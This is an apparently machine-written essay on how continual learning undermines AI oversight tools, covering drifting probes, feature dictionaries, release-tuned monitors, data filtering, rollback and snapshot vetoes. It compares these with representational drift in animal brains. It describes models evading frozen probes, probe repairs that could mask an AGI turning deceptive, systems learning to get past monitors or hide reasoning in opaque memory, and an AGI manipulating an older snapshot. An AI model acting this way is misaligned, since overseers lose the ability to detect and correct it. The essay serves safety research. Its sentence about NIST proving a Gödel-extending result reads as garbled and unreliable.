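A lifelong learner would also learn from its own ideas. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained two models for five generations, with each generation learning from text the previous one had written, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of human text. The original dictionaries fit progressively worse, especially in the late layers of the larger model. Training the dictionaries further largely restored the fit, but in the smaller model, information that a few features had carried was still spread over many.

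A dictionary can fit well and still be less useful. Suppose, for example, that feature A is 1 when a model is lying and feature B stays at 0. If retraining turns both features by 45° in the plane they share, the same activity gives about 0.71 on each. The new dictionary reconstructs the activity just as well, and a classifier that uses both features loses nothing. But a person who watches only feature A gets a weaker signal, which may now have other causes too. Gupte and colleagues found no lasting problem of this kind in their larger model. They trained each line of models only once, so the difference between the larger and smaller models may be due to chance.

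### Repairing the instruments

Duan found an easy way to repair stale probes: run the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, find a map that turns the new activations back into approximately the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the method fixed all of them. A case counted as fixed if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. Duan could also predict fairly well which probes would fail, so an operator with limited time could check those first.

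*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses probes that describe each input by its similarity to a set of reference examples. These similarities stay the same when an update rotates all the activations together, provided the operator also runs the reference examples through the updated model. With such probes, the average loss on the 3-billion-weight model stayed below 0.05.

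Duan's repair could hide a change in an AGI's values, because the map treats any consistent difference between two versions as a change of coordinates. If an AGI became slightly deceptive in everything it does, a map fitted to its current activity could turn the deceptive activity back into the old honest activity, and the old probe would then give the same scores as before. Refitting the probe with fresh labels would avoid this, but it would require examples in which someone knew whether the AGI was being honest.

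Refitting matters even more when the probe's score is used to train the system. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe shifted their activations until they evaded it. Probes that the researchers kept refitting stayed useful, and their directions rotated by up to about 90° during training. A brain-like AGI would probably also learn to evade a fixed probe if its reward included that probe's score.

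An operator could also use drift as a warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures how far a model's average activity on 115 neutral prompts has moved along seven directions linked to character traits. It takes this measurement at every checkpoint and uses it to predict emergent misalignment. *From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes limiting the movement with a training penalty on changes in dictionary features.

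None of this covers an idea that the AGI has invented for itself. People can't label examples of a concept that no human has.

### Drifting cells in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because different cells come to represent a task even after an animal has learned it. Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that could already run a virtual maze almost perfectly. Individual cells gradually came to respond to different places in the maze, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*. Decoders, programs that work out what an animal is doing from its brain activity, were less accurate when more days separated their training and test data.

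Schoonover et al. (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded the same cells in the smell-processing cortex of mice for weeks. A classifier that could identify odors on the first day was close to chance after 32 days. The change seems to be slower in the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of the same pathway. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that accuracy in awake mice fell from 52% to 33% over four weeks, still well above chance.

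Broader patterns of activity can last much longer. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020) found that a few patterns shared by many cells stayed stable for up to two years in monkeys making the same reaching movements, once the team had mathematically aligned the recordings. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* describes similar alignments between different animals. In *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, researchers used ultrasound to read small regions of the parietal cortex instead of single cells. In one monkey, their decoder still predicted the direction of planned eye movements better than chance more than 900 days later, without retraining.

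Schaffer (2023), in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, argues that the geometry of the brain's responses is stable even as the cells change. If so, the similarities between responses, which the reference-example probes use, might survive. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses the possibility that drift mostly happens in directions that the rest of the brain ignores, which would leave the brain's own readings intact.

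This suggests looking for broad patterns in an AGI and realigning them often. But the researchers could check that their alignment worked because the animals were repeating a task with a known right answer, and nobody has an equivalent check for an AGI's values.

It also isn't clear that learning causes the drift in brains. Mice may look at different parts of a familiar scene from day to day, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which cells change their responses even though the connections between them stay the same. Practice also has mixed effects. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, smelling an odor every day halves the rate of drift for that odor, while in the hippocampus experience seems to make cells less stable. So an operator couldn't assume that regular practice with a concept would keep it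 readable.

### Monitors and filters

Automatic monitors check a system's inputs, outputs or written reasoning and raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Developers tune these monitors on the version of the system they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may later raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle correctly, and miss failures that did not exist at release.

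The threshold can become wrong even if the monitor still ranks cases equally well. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless cases and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms in 1% of harmless cases and catches 95% of harmful ones. If further learning lowers every score by 1, the AUC is unchanged, but the monitor catches only 75% of harmful cases. Operators could correct this by checking a sample of recent cases by hand and resetting the threshold, provided the sample contains enough harmful cases. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security.

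Operators would also have to keep the system from learning from the monitor's verdicts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a system that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past that monitor. The essay adds that an opaque memory could let a system reason at length without writing anything down, so a monitor that reads its written reasoning would miss most of it. Procedures for getting useful work out of an untrusted model would generally become harder too, because many depend on a second model that can follow what the first is doing.

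Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training, and the resulting models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls filtering the strongest current defense against this kind of attack, but says it probably would not protect a system that keeps learning. Three hundred million tokens is roughly two thousand books, and a system that read quickly and ran for years could get through that many. A malicious user could also supply the missing facts one at a time, none of them obviously dangerous enough for a filter on new experience to catch. And an AGI that could found new sciences might work the facts out itself. Filtering could still help shape a system's character early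 in training.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback works only if the operator has a good snapshot and knows when to return to it. Storing snapshots is fairly easy. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes about two terabytes, so a year of daily snapshots would need about 730 terabytes.

Choosing a snapshot is harder. If a value starts to drift on day 100 and somebody notices on day 160, restoring a snapshot from before the drift erases at least 60 days of learning, including any discoveries and any corrections people made in that time. If nobody knows when the drift began, the cautious choice is to go back further and lose more. Removing only the bad update would save the rest, but later learning may have built on that update.

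Restoring the weights also does not undo the system's effects on the outside world. Copies that learned from the faulty system will keep what they learned, and so will people it persuaded. The restored system would have the same learning rules, so it would probably drift the same way again unless somebody changed its job or its rewards. The automatic pauses in learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could also roll the learning back, which would reduce the losses if they worked quickly enough.

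Byrnes considers having people occasionally start up an old snapshot of an AGI and let it veto some of what its successor does. This would use snapshots without throwing away what the system has learned. He thinks the idea is reasonable and maybe even good, but he worries that the later AGI might work out how to trick or manipulate the earlier one. The later AGI might also have changed for the better, as Byrnes thinks he has since he was younger, and the snapshot would then hold it back.

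The age of the snapshot also matters. A recent one could approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one, as in the Murder-Gandhi thought experiment, while one from the day of release would understand less and less of what it had to judge. People could teach the older snapshot new ideas, but that learning might make it drift in the same direction as the current model. The veto therefore seems most useful for irreversible decisions that an old version can still understand, such as whether to edit the reward function.

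### Judging every thought

In principle, people could reward or punish each of an AGI's thoughts themselves, instead of leaving this to the steering subsystem. Byrnes estimates that an AGI at human speed might have ten thoughts a second. He expects AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than that, and expects there to be millions of them before long. If a person needed five seconds to judge each thought, overseeing one AGI at 100 times human speed would take 5,000 people working at all times.

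The AGI's thoughts are patterns of activity in a huge world model, and many would involve concepts it had invented. Hiring more judges would not make these thoughts understandable. Byrnes compares evaluating them to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a list of the connections in his brain.

A commenter objected that people wouldn't need to read these patterns, because the AGI could learn to predict things people do understand, such as the future climate. Byrnes agreed and revised his argument to say that the AGI might produce a scorecard for each thought, with entries such as honesty and rule-following. But he sees no benefit in having a person grade each card, because people already know that honesty is good and a program could do the grading instantly.

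He also doesn't think a second AGI could do the judging. Even if it ran a thousand times as fast, it probably couldn't follow the thoughts of an equally capable system, and people would first have to build a safe AGI as the judge.

### What may hold up better

A brain-like AGI's learning would not change the code of its steering subsystem, so people could still read that code and monitor what it did as it ran. An operator could check every day that the code still matched the approved version and keep a log of which situations produced rewards. If an assistant began to get most of its reward from one narrow trick, the operator could see this in the log, however much the weights had changed.

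The log would be less informative about the AGI's existing values or plans. Parts of the steering subsystem, such as a face recognizer, may also be trained, and these could fail on things unlike their training examples.

The entries on the scorecard would come from what Byrnes calls thought assessors, which are learned predictors, each trained by a particular signal from the steering subsystem. In his account of phobias, for example, one of them predicts physiological arousal. An honesty assessor would learn from cases in which people knew whether the AGI was being honest, and then estimate the honesty of new thoughts. It would keep training as the world model changed, so it would work like a continually refitted probe.

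It would also face Byrnes's dilemma about updating visceral reactions, since its readings could become unreliable whether or not it kept updating. The probe experiments suggest that stopping updates permanently would be risky. Updating it only on cases people had checked carefully might be a workable compromise, but there would be few such cases for ideas people didn't understand.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much smaller if updates are bounded, meaning that the system can't move arbitrarily far from the version people tested. Methods that protect weights could enforce a bound, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior, so the bound would have to apply to something closer to behavior. Competition might also make bounds hard to keep. According to the essay, open-source developers will probably release systems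 without them, and if those systems turn out to be much more capable, companies may do the same.

If a system kept its memories as text, people could correct what it had learned without retraining it, and a filter could check those memories, which would be much smaller than everything the system had seen. One commenter on the essay thought that what an agent chooses to remember is probably better evidence of its values than what it says, because it is harder to fake. People would also need to see which notes the system retrieved and how it used them. If Byrnes is right that text can't hold the new concepts of a new science, this approach would suit ordinary jobs better than the most ambitious research.

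Operators could also switch off learning for chosen inputs, so that the system responds as usual but keeps nothing from the exchange. The essay suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output, and finds no strong reason to expect this to make a system much less capable. The same switch could stop a system from remembering dangerous biology or details of its own monitors, which would restore some of the value of data filtering. But someone would have to recognize the material in time, and a capable AGI might infer what it had missed from the gaps in its memory.

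| Method | Assumption | Effect of continued learning | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | The model represents a property in a fixed direction | The direction turns, and some probes become unusable | Realign them, or refit them with trusted labels |
| Feature dictionaries | Features keep their meanings | The fit gets worse, mostly in late layers | Retrain the dictionary and check its labels |
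| Monitors tuned at release | Scores keep the same meaning | False alarms and missed failures | Reset thresholds on recent cases, and hide verdicts from the system |
| Filtering training data | The system can't get the missing facts later | It can read them or work them out | Switch off learning for chosen inputs |
| Rollback | Somebody notices the fault soon after it starts | Every day adds learning that a rollback would erase | Frequent snapshots and automatic circuit breakers |
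| Snapshot veto | The old version understands its successor and resists manipulation | The gap in knowledge and ability grows | Limit the veto to irreversible decisions |
| Human judgment of each thought | People can keep up with the thoughts and understand them | New concepts make the thoughts unreadable | Automatic scorecards from learned signals |
| Reading the steering code and reward log | Nobody edits the code | The code stays the same, but learned values change | Daily comparison with the approved code, plus learned signals |
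| Reading text memories | Important lessons are in the text | Lessons stored in weights go unseen | Bound the changes to the weights |
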